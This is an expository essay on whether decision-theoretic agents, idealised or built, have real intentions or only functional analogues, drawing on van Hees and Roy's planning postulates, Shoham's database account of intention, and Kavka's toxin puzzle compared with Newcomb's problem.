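# Whether decision-theoretic agents have real intentions or only functional analogues

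## What a decision-theoretic agent is, and what is meant by an intention

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and values. A decision-theoretic agent, idealised or built, follows the orthodox version of the theory by choosing the option with the highest expected utility, given its probabilities and utilities. Economists model consumers and firms as such agents, philosophers use them to study rationality, and engineers write programs that approximate them. Some of these agents also settle in advance what they will do later, and then do it. A person who did this would be forming an intention and carrying it out. Whether a decision-theoretic agent is doing the same depends partly on how it works inside and partly on what an intention is, which philosophers disagree about a good deal.

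### Options, probabilities and utilities

The agent faces a set of options. What comes of each option depends on the state of the world, which the agent does not control and may not know. The agent has a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, a number for how good the outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an option a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the probability of s, and u(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent takes a and s obtains.

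The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone going for a stroll who can take an umbrella or leave it. With the umbrella, the stroll is comfortable whatever the weather. Without it, the stroll is very comfortable if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains. Suppose the utilities are 7 for comfortable, 10 for very comfortable and 0 for miserable, and the probability of rain is 0.4. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7 and leaving it has 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the agent takes it. If the probability of rain falls to 0.2, the expected utility of leaving it rises to 8, so the agent leaves it.

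These numbers measure preference, not necessarily pleasure or money, and can be constructed from choices between lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 3/4. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such numbers can always be constructed, and the agent represented as maximising expected utility, if its preferences meet four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries. Its preferences must not run in circles. No outcome can be so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Whatever two lotteries have in common must make no difference to the choice between them. As *Will artificial agents pursue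 power by default?* (2025) points out, expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

A decision tree represents choices made over time. It has choice points, where the agent picks a branch, and chance points, where chance determines the branch. *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy, 2007) gives a small example. The agent first chooses between taking a payoff of 40 and going on. If it goes on, a fair coin is tossed. Heads gives a payoff of 100, and tails leads to a second choice, between payoffs of 0 and 100. The agent works backwards from the ends of the tree. After tails it would choose 100 over 0, so the expected payoff of going on is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100, which is more than 40.

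A strategy for this tree specifies a choice at both choice points, even where the earlier choice makes the later one irrelevant. For example, "take the 40, and after tails pick 100" is a strategy, although an agent that takes the 40 never sees the coin. A plan of action specifies choices only at the points the agent can still reach while following the plan. The tree has four strategies but three plans of action, and the best plan is "go on, and after tails pick 100".

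van Hees and Roy spell out how much the textbook agent takes for granted. It can represent any decision problem, however large, compute the solution at no cost in time or effort, and never slip when it acts. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, drew the extreme consequence: such a person has a single decision to make in a lifetime, namely how to live. A bounded agent, with limited time, memory or computing power, is in a different position and has to leave many of its later choices open.

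### A description from outside, or a procedure inside

The description so far does not settle whether the agent itself contains the probabilities and utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The proof does not require the agent to consult those utilities.

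Okasha (2015) distinguishes two readings of decision theory in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. Economists typically adopt the behaviouristic reading, in which probabilities and utilities merely represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers more often adopt the mentalistic reading, in which both are psychologically real. Okasha thinks the mentalistic reading is better for describing agents and the behaviouristic one is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose.

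The difference matters a great deal for intentions. Two machines could make identical choices in the coin tree, and the same utility function could fit both. The first works out the whole plan at the start, stores "after tails, pick 100", and follows that instruction when tails comes up. The second stores nothing. It goes on because going on has the higher expected value, and after tails it calculates again and finds that 100 is more than 0. Only the first machine carries forward something that looks like an intention formed in advance, unless a standing disposition to recalculate also counts as one.

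Fitting utilities from outside is uninformative in other ways too. Lyle Zynda observed in 2000 that whenever an agent's preferences fit a model with probabilities and expected utility, they also fit a model in which the agent maximises some other quantity using degrees of belief that are not probabilities. Anyone who holds that the probabilities are real then has to say whether the two models describe different psychologies or the same one in different notations, a problem that *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses. And if the utility function is unrestricted, anything can be described as maximising expected utility. If every outcome is equally good, for example, whatever a stone does is optimal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes this point formally, and adds that such a model makes no false predictions but no substantive ones either.

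*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is part of the work on "as-if" agency, which follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one can treat a system as an agent if doing so makes sense of it. The paper interprets a system's observable behaviour without reference to its internal state, and casts doubt on whether one can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents by asking if their behaviour is optimal for some task. This limits what a description of behaviour can establish, but it is not evidence that a system lacks internal states such as intentions, since people have intentions and their choices can be described in the same external way.

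Some agents explicitly calculate which option is best. The robot taxi imagined in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) scores each route for time, cost, comfort and reaching the destination, then takes the one with the best overall trade-off. The scores are quantities in the machine, and changing them would change where it goes. Chess programs do something similar, but they can't follow every line of play to the end of the game. Exact maximisation assumes unbounded computing power, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes. The programs therefore cut the game tree short and use an evaluation in place of the final outcome. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) extends the theory to trees truncated in this way and identifies such evaluations as the basis of the tree search in recent chess software.

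Reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, is a less clear case. According to *Math for AI safety*, it encodes an objective explicitly, because a numerical reward function scores what the agent does. But the scoring shapes the agent during training. We would have to examine the trained agent to find out whether it calculates expected reward, or an expectation of anything, when it acts.

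So decision theory describes an inner process in which one could look for an intention only if it is read as a procedure rather than as a description.

### Three forms of intention

On Sunday night a woman intends to take the nine o'clock train the next morning. This is a future-directed intention, which she has before the act and perhaps before doing anything about it. She opens a cupboard with the intention of finding her suitcase. Here the intention is her aim in opening the cupboard. She packs the suitcase intentionally, but creases a shirt along the way without meaning to.

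The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) says the main task for a philosophy of intention is to explain what these three forms have in common. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* opened the modern debate in 1957, thought it implausible that the word has three different meanings. If she is right, an account that explains only one form has probably missed something. Any proposal about artificial agents runs this risk, because a decision tree can represent intentions for the future much more easily than the aim with which an agent acts.

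In 1963, Donald Davidson tried to do without intentions as states of mind. He held that stating the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the act in light of what she wants and believes. By 1978 he had given this up because of what he called pure intending. Someone can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no act yet to redescribe. Davidson saw no reason to accept a state of intending in that case but deny that it is also present when she writes the review. Most philosophers of action have followed him in treating intention as a mental state and using it to explain both acting intentionally and acting with a further aim.

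Followers of Anscombe disagree. They hold that to intend to do something is to be already under way in doing it, however little progress there has been, a view Michael Thompson has worked out most fully. Ordinary speech gives them some support, since "She is visiting the zoo on Thursday" sounds natural on Monday, before she has taken any step. They also point out that people explain what they do by an intention or by a larger action, almost interchangeably. We can say that she is cracking eggs because she intends to make an omelette, or because she is making one. If intending is being on the way to the finished act, we should expect the two explanations to go together. The view also accounts for why people intend to *do* things, whereas they can believe or hope that practically anything is the case.

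The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention raises several difficulties for this view. A man can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which needs no preparation, and it is hard to see how he has already begun. Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn still has that intention, though she can no longer be in the process of walking home by the shortest route. Other intentions have logically complex objects, such as not to be hit by a car, to have wine or dessert but not both, or to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio. It is difficult to name an action that someone with such an intention is now performing. Defenders of Thompson's view can reply that an action may be only barely in progress, but at some point this makes the claim hard to test. These difficulties do not refute the view, but they show that it is incomplete as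 it stands.

The conditional cases matter for decision-theoretic agents, whose plans contain many of them. "After tails, pick 100" is an intention, if it is one, about an action that may never start. Anyone who thinks of intentions as states can ask whether something in the agent holds that instruction and later guides the choice. A follower of Anscombe would ask whether the agent's conduct has the form of an action in progress, so that we can explain each step by the larger thing the agent is doing, rather than look for a stored instruction. The state view is the majority view and makes the question about machines easier to investigate, but neither fact is evidence that it is true.

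### Desire, prediction and intentionality

Intending to do something involves wanting to do it, at least in the thin sense in which even a reluctant person wants to do what she sets out to do. But a person can want to do something without intending to do it. She can want to hear a concert in Paris tomorrow evening and also want to see a film in Amsterdam at the same hour, though she cannot rationally intend both. Even her strongest desire may leave the matter open, since she can feel it fully without having made up her mind. The idea that intending adds some commitment to act is central to Michael Bratman's planning theory, the most influential account of intentions as mental states.

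This is the first point at which a decision-theoretic agent might fall short of having intentions. The agent most prefers the option with the highest expected utility, and this seems to be the same as desiring it most. If an intention is more than a predominant desire, ranking the options is not enough to form one, and we have to look for the intention in what the agent does with the ranking.

Nor is an intention a prediction. In the Homeric story Ulysses foresees that if he sails past the sirens unrestrained he will stay on their island for good, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He predicts that he would stay. He does not intend to, and he acts to prevent it. The two also go wrong in different ways. If the woman with the suitcase stays in bed on Monday for no good reason, a friend who had predicted that she would catch the train made an error of judgement, while her own failure, on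 Anscombe's account, is one of performance. (Whether an intention nevertheless includes a belief about what one will do is a separate dispute.)

This distinction is less clear in decision trees. An agent that works backwards through a tree has to value reaching a later choice point, and in the set-up of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* it does so by assuming that it will go on maximising expected utility. Read that way, "after tails I pick 100" is a forecast of the agent's own conduct. The forecast will come true because the agent will prefer 100 to 0 when the time comes. The forecast itself doesn't contribute to that later choice, whereas an intention is supposed to.

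Intentionality, finally, is a technical term for the property of being about something. A belief that the train leaves at nine is about the train, and so is the hope that it will be late. Both have intentionality, but neither is an intention. Dennett's "intentional stance" is named for this broader property. Someone who adopts the stance toward a chess computer attributes beliefs and goals to the machine, not just intentions. Intentions also have intentionality, since one always intends something in particular. An artificial agent would therefore have to meet two conditions to have intentions. Its internal states would have to be about things such as trains or chess pieces, and one of those states would have to be related to its conduct in the way that intentions are. A program that represented the world but never settled on doing anything could meet only the first condition.

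### Three versions of the question

"Does this agent have intentions?" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

The question of whether an agent has intentions can mean whether it has a state with the role of an intention. A state's role is what typically produces it, what it does alongside other states, and what it leads to. For a built agent, this is largely an empirical question. One can read the code, look for a stored plan, alter the plan and see whether the later act changes, or give the agent new information and see whether it reconsiders the plan. An idealised agent has no code, so the evidence is what follows from its definition. In both cases we need to know the role beforehand, and we use theories of human intention to describe it. The answer may well be partial. For instance, a machine could keep to a plan over time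 without treating the effects the plan aimed at any differently from its side effects.

The question can also be whether having that role is enough for a state to be an intention. Functionalists say it is, because they hold that a mental state's role makes it the kind of state it is. Others require something further, such as content that is really the agent's own and not read into it by its users. On their view, a state that only fills the role is a functional analogue of an intention. Two people could therefore agree on everything the machine's stored plan does and still disagree about whether the machine intends anything. Arguments about minds in general bear on this disagreement, but more tests of the machine do not. One such argument is about whether the further requirement would also exclude creatures that plainly have intentions.

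The question may instead be about the word "intention". Someone building a formal model may want it to stand for something already in the model. Van Hees and Roy, for example, treat an ideal agent's intentions as plans of action, at least where having the intention has no effects apart from those of the act. The choice of definition is practical and depends on what the definition allows one to explain or prove, how far it departs from ordinary usage, and which cases it gets wrong. A court deciding about guilt might reasonably want a narrower definition than a decision theorist does. If "intention" is defined as the plan an agent picks, every agent that picks a plan has intentions, but whether any of them has what the woman had on Sunday night is still an open question.

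## Defining intention as whatever the agent decides to do

The simplest way to find intentions in a decision-theoretic agent is to say that it intends whatever it decides to do, and that intending requires nothing more. Every such agent makes choices, so under this decision definition we would not have to look for a further state. The definition also fits much of ordinary speech. Someone who has decided to take the nine o'clock train normally intends to take it, and it would be odd to ask whether she had also formed the intention.

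### Van Hees and Roy's version

Van Hees and Roy make the best formal case for the definition. They take features that Bratman's planning theory attributes to human intentions, state them as conditions on an agent facing a decision tree, and argue that an ideal agent's intentions to act reduce to plans of action. They claim this only for intentions without autonomous effects, meaning consequences that an intention has other than through the intended act.

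They distinguish outcome intentions, such as the intention to be in France next week, from action intentions, such as the intention to take the plane there. An outcome intention is a set of outcomes, any of which would fulfil it. The intention to hear a Bob Dylan concert, for example, is the set of all outcomes in which the agent is at one. An action intention is a plan of action or part of one. Before facing the tree, the agent already has a collection of outcome intentions, Mₓ, and a collection of action intentions, Mₐ.

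Postulate 1 is a consistency condition on outcome intentions. The agent must have at least one (Mₓ ≠ ∅), it must not intend an impossible outcome (∅ ∉ Mₓ), and if it intends A and intends B, it must also intend A and B together (A ∩ B ∈ Mₓ). An agent that intends to hear Dylan and intends to be in Paris therefore intends to hear Dylan in Paris. The intersection of all its outcome intentions is its most specific one, ↓Mₓ, which represents the agent's end.

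The other postulates are easier to follow with the coin tree introduced earlier. Here a1 stands for going on, a2 for taking the 40, a3 for choosing 0 after tails, and a4 for choosing 100 after tails.

Postulate 2 requires action intentions to fit together. If p and p′ are in Mₐ, then so is p ∪ p′, the two sets of instructions combined. The agent can't intend both to take the 40 and to pick 100 after tails, because taking the 40 ends the game, so no plan contains both instructions. Combining all the action intentions gives ↑Mₐ, the agent's most complete action intention.

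Postulate 3 connects means with ends by requiring that some p in Mₐ satisfy π(p) ⊆ ↓Mₓ, where π(p) is the set of outcomes that remain possible if the agent follows p. For example, an agent that intends to end up with 100 satisfies the postulate if it intends to go on and to pick 100 after tails, because it then gets 100 whichever way the coin lands. Intending only to go on would not be enough, because the agent might still pick 0 after tails.

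This condition also restricts the ends an agent can have. If a4 had a utility of 200 instead of 100, the best plan would still be to go on and choose a4 after tails, with an expected utility of 150. But the agent could not intend to get 200, because it cannot make the coin land tails. It could intend at most to get either 100 or 200. Van Hees and Roy accept this result and compare it to a lottery, where a person can intend to buy a ticket but hardly to win.

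Under Postulate 4, ↑Mₐ is a full plan of action, so the agent has settled every choice it might still face. Under Postulate 5, if plan p has a higher expected utility than plan p′ and p is not in Mₐ, then p′ is not in Mₐ either. An agent may therefore intend a plan only if it also intends every better one.

In the original tree, the plan (a1, a4) is worth 100, a2 is worth 40, and (a1, a3) is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. By Postulate 4, the agent intends at least one complete plan, and by Postulate 2 it intends no more than one, since two different complete plans conflict somewhere. If that plan were (a1, a3), the agent would not intend the better plan (a1, a4), which Postulate 5 forbids. The same reasoning excludes a2. So ↑Mₐ is (a1, a4), the solution of the tree.

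The postulates determine much less about the agent's goal. An agent that intends to get 100 satisfies all five, but so does an agent whose only outcome intention is to get some payoff, since (a1, a4) secures that too. So even in this simple case, we can know what the agent has decided to do without knowing what it is trying to achieve.

### Why an ideal agent needs no partial plans

The reduction of intentions to plans depends mostly on Postulate 4, which is also where the model differs most from people. Human plans are typically partial. Someone who intends to go to Paris may decide to take the train but leave the departure time for later, because she lacks the time and memory to settle everything now. Van Hees and Roy argue that an ideal agent has no such reason to wait and will be willing to carry through a complete plan. In the extreme case, which Savage describes, the agent makes only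 one decision in its lifetime.

Savage admitted that he was deliberately pretending that thinking takes no time or effort. He suspected that any formal attempt to fix this by treating deliberation as another act the agent has to choose would lead to an endless regress, though he had not explored the idea carefully. The regress would arise because deciding how long to deliberate also takes deliberation.

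The argument for Postulate 4 shows that an ideal agent *can* settle everything in advance. But if thinking takes no effort, the agent loses nothing by putting it off. An agent that chooses only its next move, and solves the rest of the tree afresh at every choice point, does exactly as well as one that fixes the whole plan at the start. So the idealisation that makes partial plans pointless also removes most of the reason for having a plan at all. Van Hees and Roy call it natural to assume that an ideal agent's intentions are complete plans, but they do not prove it, and an agent that never plans ahead is just as ideal.

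Van Hees and Roy do find one use for intentions, which is to break ties. Suppose taking the money at the start pays 100 instead of 40. Then a2 and (a1, a4) have the same expected utility. The postulates allow the agent to intend one of them but not both, so an agent that already has an intention knows what to do. Van Hees and Roy show that, given their postulates, exactly one plan both agrees with all the agent's action intentions and maximises expected utility. Roy (2008), in *Thinking before Acting*, illustrates the difficulty with Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide between two equally desirable stacks of hay.

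Intentions have a real but small role in breaking ties, since picking at random would also have saved Buridan's ass. An ideal agent also doesn't need an intention to keep its later choices in line with its earlier ones. Suppose a trip to Paris and a trip to Amsterdam are equally good, and the agent picks at random and buys a ticket to Paris. When it later books a hotel, the two cities are no longer tied, because a room in Amsterdam is now useless. But an earlier intention does let the agent, or someone who has to coordinate with it, know beforehand which of the tied plans it will follow.

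Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, had already defended a similar reduction, to strategies rather than plans. Bratman characterises intentions by their functions, so Roy looks for a counterpart to each function in the strategy of an ideal game player. Like an intention, a strategy controls conduct once the player has adopted it. Rational intentions do not conflict, and a strategy cannot contain conflicting instructions because it assigns one action to each choice point. Human plans rank general aims above specific ones, but the ideal player's utilities already reflect everything it cares about. Intentions also stop people from considering incompatible options, but a player with a complete strategy has nothing left to deliberate about.

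Stability is the hardest function for Roy to match. An ideal player never reconsiders its strategy, but a person who never reconsidered an intention, whatever she learned, would be irrationally stubborn. Roy replies that nothing the player learns can surprise it, because before the game starts it has already taken into account all the information that could become available during play.

Roy concludes that plans and strategies are functionally equivalent for ideal agents. He has a good case for control and consistency, but for most of the other functions he shows only the weaker result that an ideal player can do without them. Someone who is never tempted does not need willpower, but we would not conclude that she has something equivalent to it. Moreover, a strategy is a mathematical function from choice points to actions, and it controls a player's actions only if she adopts it. The game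 tree does not represent adoption.

Strategies also match intentions less well than plans do, because a strategy includes instructions for choices the agent will never reach, and the agent need not intend anything about those choices. Roy regards these extra instructions as harmless, which is true for predicting play. The later paper avoids the problem by using plans.

A model of choice can include intentions without reducing them to anything else. In *Intentions and Plans in Decision and Game Theory* (2006), van Hees and Roy add intentions as an extra parameter and leave open whether strategies, preferences or beliefs could define them. They show that agents can use these intentions to select among options and to simplify decision problems. Since intentions are useful even in a model that doesn't define them as whatever the agent decides to do, their usefulness in decision theory is not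 an argument for that definition.

### Intentions as entries in a database

A program that plans ahead has to store its planned actions. Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist, built an account of intention on this fact in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). Van Zee and Doder's *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* describes the account as consisting of a planner, a database of beliefs and a database of intentions. An intention is an entry (a, t), meaning that the agent will perform action a at time t. The planner supplies these entries, and Shoham's theory does not depend on how it arrives at them.

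The entries must be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs. If one intended action immediately follows another, the results of the first must not rule out what the second requires. An agent that intends an action must believe that the action will have its usual results. It need not believe that the conditions for performing the action will hold, but it must not believe that they won't. Shoham considers this optimism a good match for how planning programs work.

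Van Zee and Doder give the example of an agent that wants to attend a workshop and then a conference but can afford only one of them. The agent correctly believes that each trip is possible on its own. An earlier formal version of Shoham's account checked the conditions for each action separately, so it accepted both intentions. Van Zee and Doder require instead that the agent could carry out all its intentions in a single course of events. The database accepts a new intention if it is compatible with the agent's beliefs, and removes no more of the old intentions than necessary.

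*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) adds that intentions support further beliefs. A household robot that intends to buy food comes to believe it will be able to cook, and can plan the cooking on that basis. If it learns it has no money, it should drop the intention. It then loses the belief about cooking too, and perhaps other plans that relied on it. This is closer to human planning than van Hees and Roy's model, in which the agent starts with its intentions already formed and never learns anything unexpected.

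The database only records decisions. Van Zee and colleagues assume that the agent has already committed itself to a new intention by the time the database receives it. Their example shows how the record can differ from the agent's commitments. A robot intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment later, and cannot pay for both, but it could rob a bank in between. If robbery is the only way to do both, the database may imply that the robot will rob the bank, even if the robot would do anything to avoid it. The database has no entry for the robbery, so on a strict reading the robot does not intend it. A person who noticed that her plans required a robbery would have to drop a purchase or decide to commit the crime. The database forces neither choice, because its conditions only require consistency, and a plan that includes the robbery is consistent. Van Zee and Doder acknowledge that this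 notion of intention is quite restrictive and leaves out important characteristics.

### Three readings of "what the agent decides to do"

So far "what the agent decides to do" has covered three different things.

Intention can mean the output of the agent's present deliberation. On this *output reading*, an agent intends to pick 100 after tails if its present calculation ends with a plan that includes doing so. Roy's thesis calls this the historical view of intentions and quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that intending is as close to acting as reasoning alone can bring us.

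"Whatever the agent decides to do" can also mean what the agent will actually choose when the time comes. On this *forecast reading*, an agent that works backwards through a decision tree is calculating its own intentions when it predicts its later choices.

"Intention" can also mean an earlier state that governs the later choice. On this *control reading*, the agent intends to pick 100 after tails only if something it settled beforehand will lead it to do so. Philosophers who treat intentions as inputs to deliberation, as Bratman does, mean something like this, although they require more than control.

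The readings disagree about a machine that works out the whole coin tree at the start and then discards its calculation. The coin lands tails. Before the machine chooses, someone raises the payoff of a3 from 0 to 150 without warning. The machine calculates again and picks a3. On the output reading, the machine intended at the start to choose a4 after tails, because its original calculation ended with (a1, a4). On the forecast reading, it intended a3, because it later chose a3. On the control reading, it intended neither, because it kept nothing from the start that could influence the later choice.

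Suppose a second machine stores the instruction "after tails, a4" and follows it without rechecking the payoffs. It gets 100 instead of 150, but on all three readings it intended a4.

An ideal agent never faces a surprise of this kind and never makes mistakes. Barring ties, it will later choose what it plans now, so the output and forecast readings always agree. This is probably why formal theorists can write "plan" without specifying which reading they mean. The control reading is still different, since an ideal agent may recalculate at every step and choose the same acts without any earlier state having governed them. A database entry can satisfy the control reading only if the part of the program that acts uses the entry.

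### Stipulation, theory or replacement

How much the decision definition tells us also depends on what kind of definition it is. If it is a stipulation, it only fixes how someone will use a word. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, describes programs whose state consists of beliefs, decisions, capabilities and obligations, and calls this state mental because it has those components. A programmer is free to name components this way, and we are equally free to stipulate that "intention" means "selected plan", but doing so leaves nothing to investigate. If we stipulated that a car is hungry when its tank is nearly empty, cars would sometimes be hungry by definition, and we would have learned nothing about hunger.

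As a theory of what intentions are, the definition has to give the right answers in clear human cases. The forecast reading gives the wrong answer when the woman who decided on Sunday to take the train stays in bed on Monday. It implies that she never intended to take the train, but she intended to and then didn't.

The output reading does better, but some intentions seem to exist without decisions. A man who has cycled to work every day for years intends to cycle tomorrow, though he has not thought about it for a long time. A defender could say that he decided once, years ago, or that he decides each evening without noticing. The first reply requires something that has lasted since that decision, which leads to the control reading. The second assumes a decision whose only evidence is the intention itself.

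Postulate 3 also conflicts with ordinary cases. A darts player throws intending to hit the bull's-eye, although she can't guarantee it, just as the agent in the coin tree can't guarantee tails. One could relax the condition. In *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, Roy restricts an agent to options that give at least a probability p of getting something it intends. With p below 1, an agent can pursue an outcome it can't secure. But the model does not fix p, and if p is low enough, the buyer of a lottery ticket may intend to win after all.

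Defenders can answer all these cases by restricting the theory to ideal agents, who do not oversleep or act from habit. The human counterexamples then no longer apply, but neither does the human evidence for the theory. The reason for calling an ideal agent's plan an intention was its resemblance to what people have when they intend something. It is hard to see why that resemblance should support the theory if differences from people don't count against it.

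Someone might also grant that "the plan the agent selects" is not what people ordinarily mean by "intention" but propose it as a replacement because it is clearer or more productive. We should then judge the definition by whether it helps us explain, prove or build anything. Tie-breaking is a modest success by that standard, and Shoham's database has done more. In *Why Knowledge Representation Matters* (2016), an essay for Communications of the ACM, he recalls that his approach was computationally motivated and led him to wonder what would happen if a calendar could hold richer and more flexible types of intention. *Turning personal calendars into scheduling assistants* describes such a calendar, which represents intentions, plans and goals as well as events, and uses an optimisation algorithm to draw up schedules. According to van Zee and Doder, Shoham and two colleagues developed the ideas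 into an application called Timeful, which Google bought in 2015.

That is a good record for a replacement concept, but it is little evidence about whether machines have intentions, because the intentions a calendar program tracks are its user's. If she enters that she intends to run three times a week, the program can schedule the runs without intending to run. The concept helps the program keep track of her intentions whether or not it has any of its own.

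### From "it decided to" to "it intends to"

The decision definition is appealing mostly because of a short inference from "the agent decided to do A" to "the agent intends to do A." Stated in full, this inference has four premises.

- The agent's calculation selected A.
- To select A in this way is to decide to do A.
- An agent that decides to do A forms an intention to do A.
- An intention lasts until the agent carries it out or gives it up, and this agent has done neither.

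It would follow that the agent intends to do A.

One can object that, on the behaviouristic reading of decision theory, an agent need not calculate anything. A defender can respond by limiting the argument to agents that do calculate. This restriction matters little if we are interested in machines such as the robot taxi, but it means giving up the claim that anything with orderly preferences has intentions.

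It is less clear whether selecting is deciding. Someone may conclude that going to the dentist is best and still not have made up her mind to go, and perhaps the machine's calculation also ends only in a verdict about what is best. The natural reply is that ideal agents always do what has the highest expected utility, so the act always follows the verdict. This is convincing for the next move, since the machine calculates that a1 is best and then does a1. But when it calculates that a4 would be best after tails, no act follows yet. Until the coin lands, the machine has only a verdict about a4, unless it also stores an instruction.

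The step from deciding to intending looks safest because people normally come to intend something by deciding, in the ordinary sense, to do it. If "decide" means only "calculate which option is best", the third premise needs its own argument. If it has its ordinary meaning, the second premise already assumes much of what the argument was supposed to prove. In his paper on bounded agents, Roy mentions a crucial difference between deciding on a way of achieving a plan and adopting an intention, citing a case about bombers and side effects, but he leaves it out of his model. A defender can still reasonably argue that the output of the calculation does for the machine what a decision does for a person, but the conclusion would then depend on what the output does and would not follow from a definition alone.

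The last premise is a problem because a decision is over in a moment, whereas an intention can last for years. The woman still intends to catch the train while she is asleep on Sunday night. The machine that discards its calculation seems to have nothing comparable. A defender may point out that, at any time before the coin lands, the machine is disposed to choose a4 if it faces the choice with the current payoffs. A sleeping person's intention is presumably a disposition of some sort too.

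But the machine had this disposition before it calculated anything. The disposition comes from the machine's utilities and its habit of maximising, and would have been the same if the machine had never looked ahead to the later choice. The woman's decision did change something, since she might have been undecided between the train and the car before she made it. A machine's decision can make the same kind of difference when two plans tie, because its utilities don't settle which one to choose. That choice will last only if the machine records it and later acts on the record. Doing so would be good evidence of something like an intention, but the decision definition requires neither the record nor its influence on what the machine does.

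## The toxin puzzle: when deciding and intending come apart

Van Hees and Roy's reduction of intentions to plans leaves out intentions with autonomous effects. In the best-known example, an agent gains a great deal by intending to do something and nothing by doing it. Kavka (1983) invented the case in *The Toxin Puzzle*, and philosophers have used it ever since to test how intending relates to deciding.

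### Kavka's offer

A billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of someone. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will determine whether she has that intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she is free to change her mind after she is paid.

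The million is harder to win than it looks, because if she plans at midnight to collect it and leave the vial alone, she does not intend to drink. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend to. The contract forbids her to give herself a further reason to drink, for example by promising it to someone who would never release her, or by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. It also rules out hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. A promise to herself would help only if she took pride in never releasing herself from one, and she does not.

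Kavka explains her difficulty by claiming that intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting, which are things the agent values about the act or its possible consequences. On this view, nobody can intend an act she has no reason to perform, at least if she has substantial reasons against it. By tomorrow afternoon she will either have the million or not, and drinking cannot change that. She knows at midnight that she will then have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. She therefore cannot intend to drink, or can do so only with extreme difficulty, even though a million dollars is an excellent reason for intending it.

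Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. Our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

He also argues that if intentions were decisions, and decisions were acts of will fully under her control, she could win simply by deciding at midnight to drink the toxin. A defender of the decision definition can reply that deciding is no more voluntary than intending. She can mutter "I will drink that toxin" as often as she likes, but she can't decide to drink it while expecting not to. The puzzle therefore counts against the decision definition only when combined with the view that an agent can decide whatever it would benefit from deciding.

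The most disputed premise is that intentions have to rest on reasons for acting. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* calls a view of this kind the Right Kind of Reasons account and notes that several philosophers reject it. They think people can form intentions, sometimes rationally, because of the benefits of forming them. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, discusses Howard Sobel's example of someone offered a nickel for intending now to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. The nickel comes at once, and handing over the pencil earns nothing more. Forming that intention seems easy. But Kavka's premise only covers acts the agent has substantial reasons against, and handing over a pencil is hardly any trouble, so the example counts against the general account more than against Kavka.

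### The scanner as a predictor

What the scanner has to detect depends on which reading of "whatever the agent decides to do" we adopt.

On the output reading, the agent intends to drink if its calculation at midnight ends with a plan that includes drinking. An agent that reasons backwards from the afternoon never arrives at such a plan, because not drinking is better then whether or not the money has come. Another agent might score each plan by everything that follows from selecting it, including the scanner's result. That agent would select a plan to drink, and might recalculate in the afternoon and pour the toxin away. On the output reading, it intended to drink and so won the money, even if it could foresee at midnight that it wouldn't drink. Kavka thinks nobody can win the money that way.

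On the forecast reading, the agent intends to drink if it will drink. The scanner is then a predictor, and the case resembles Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a version in which her predictions have been right 99% of the time.

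Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. It recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't affect what is in the opaque box and the other box adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. It recommends taking only the opaque box, since agents who do so nearly always find $1 million in it.

Drinking the toxin corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. Suppose the day of illness is as bad as losing $10,000, and the scanner correctly classifies 99% of agents who will drink and 99% of those who won't. An agent disposed to drink, which drinks whether or not the money arrives, can expect

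0.99 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $980,000.

An agent disposed not to drink gets the million only when the scanner makes a mistake, so it can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. If the scanner's accuracy is p, the two dispositions are equally good when

p × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = (1 − p) × $1,000,000,

which gives p = 0.505. A scanner barely better than a coin toss is enough to make the disposition to drink the more profitable one.

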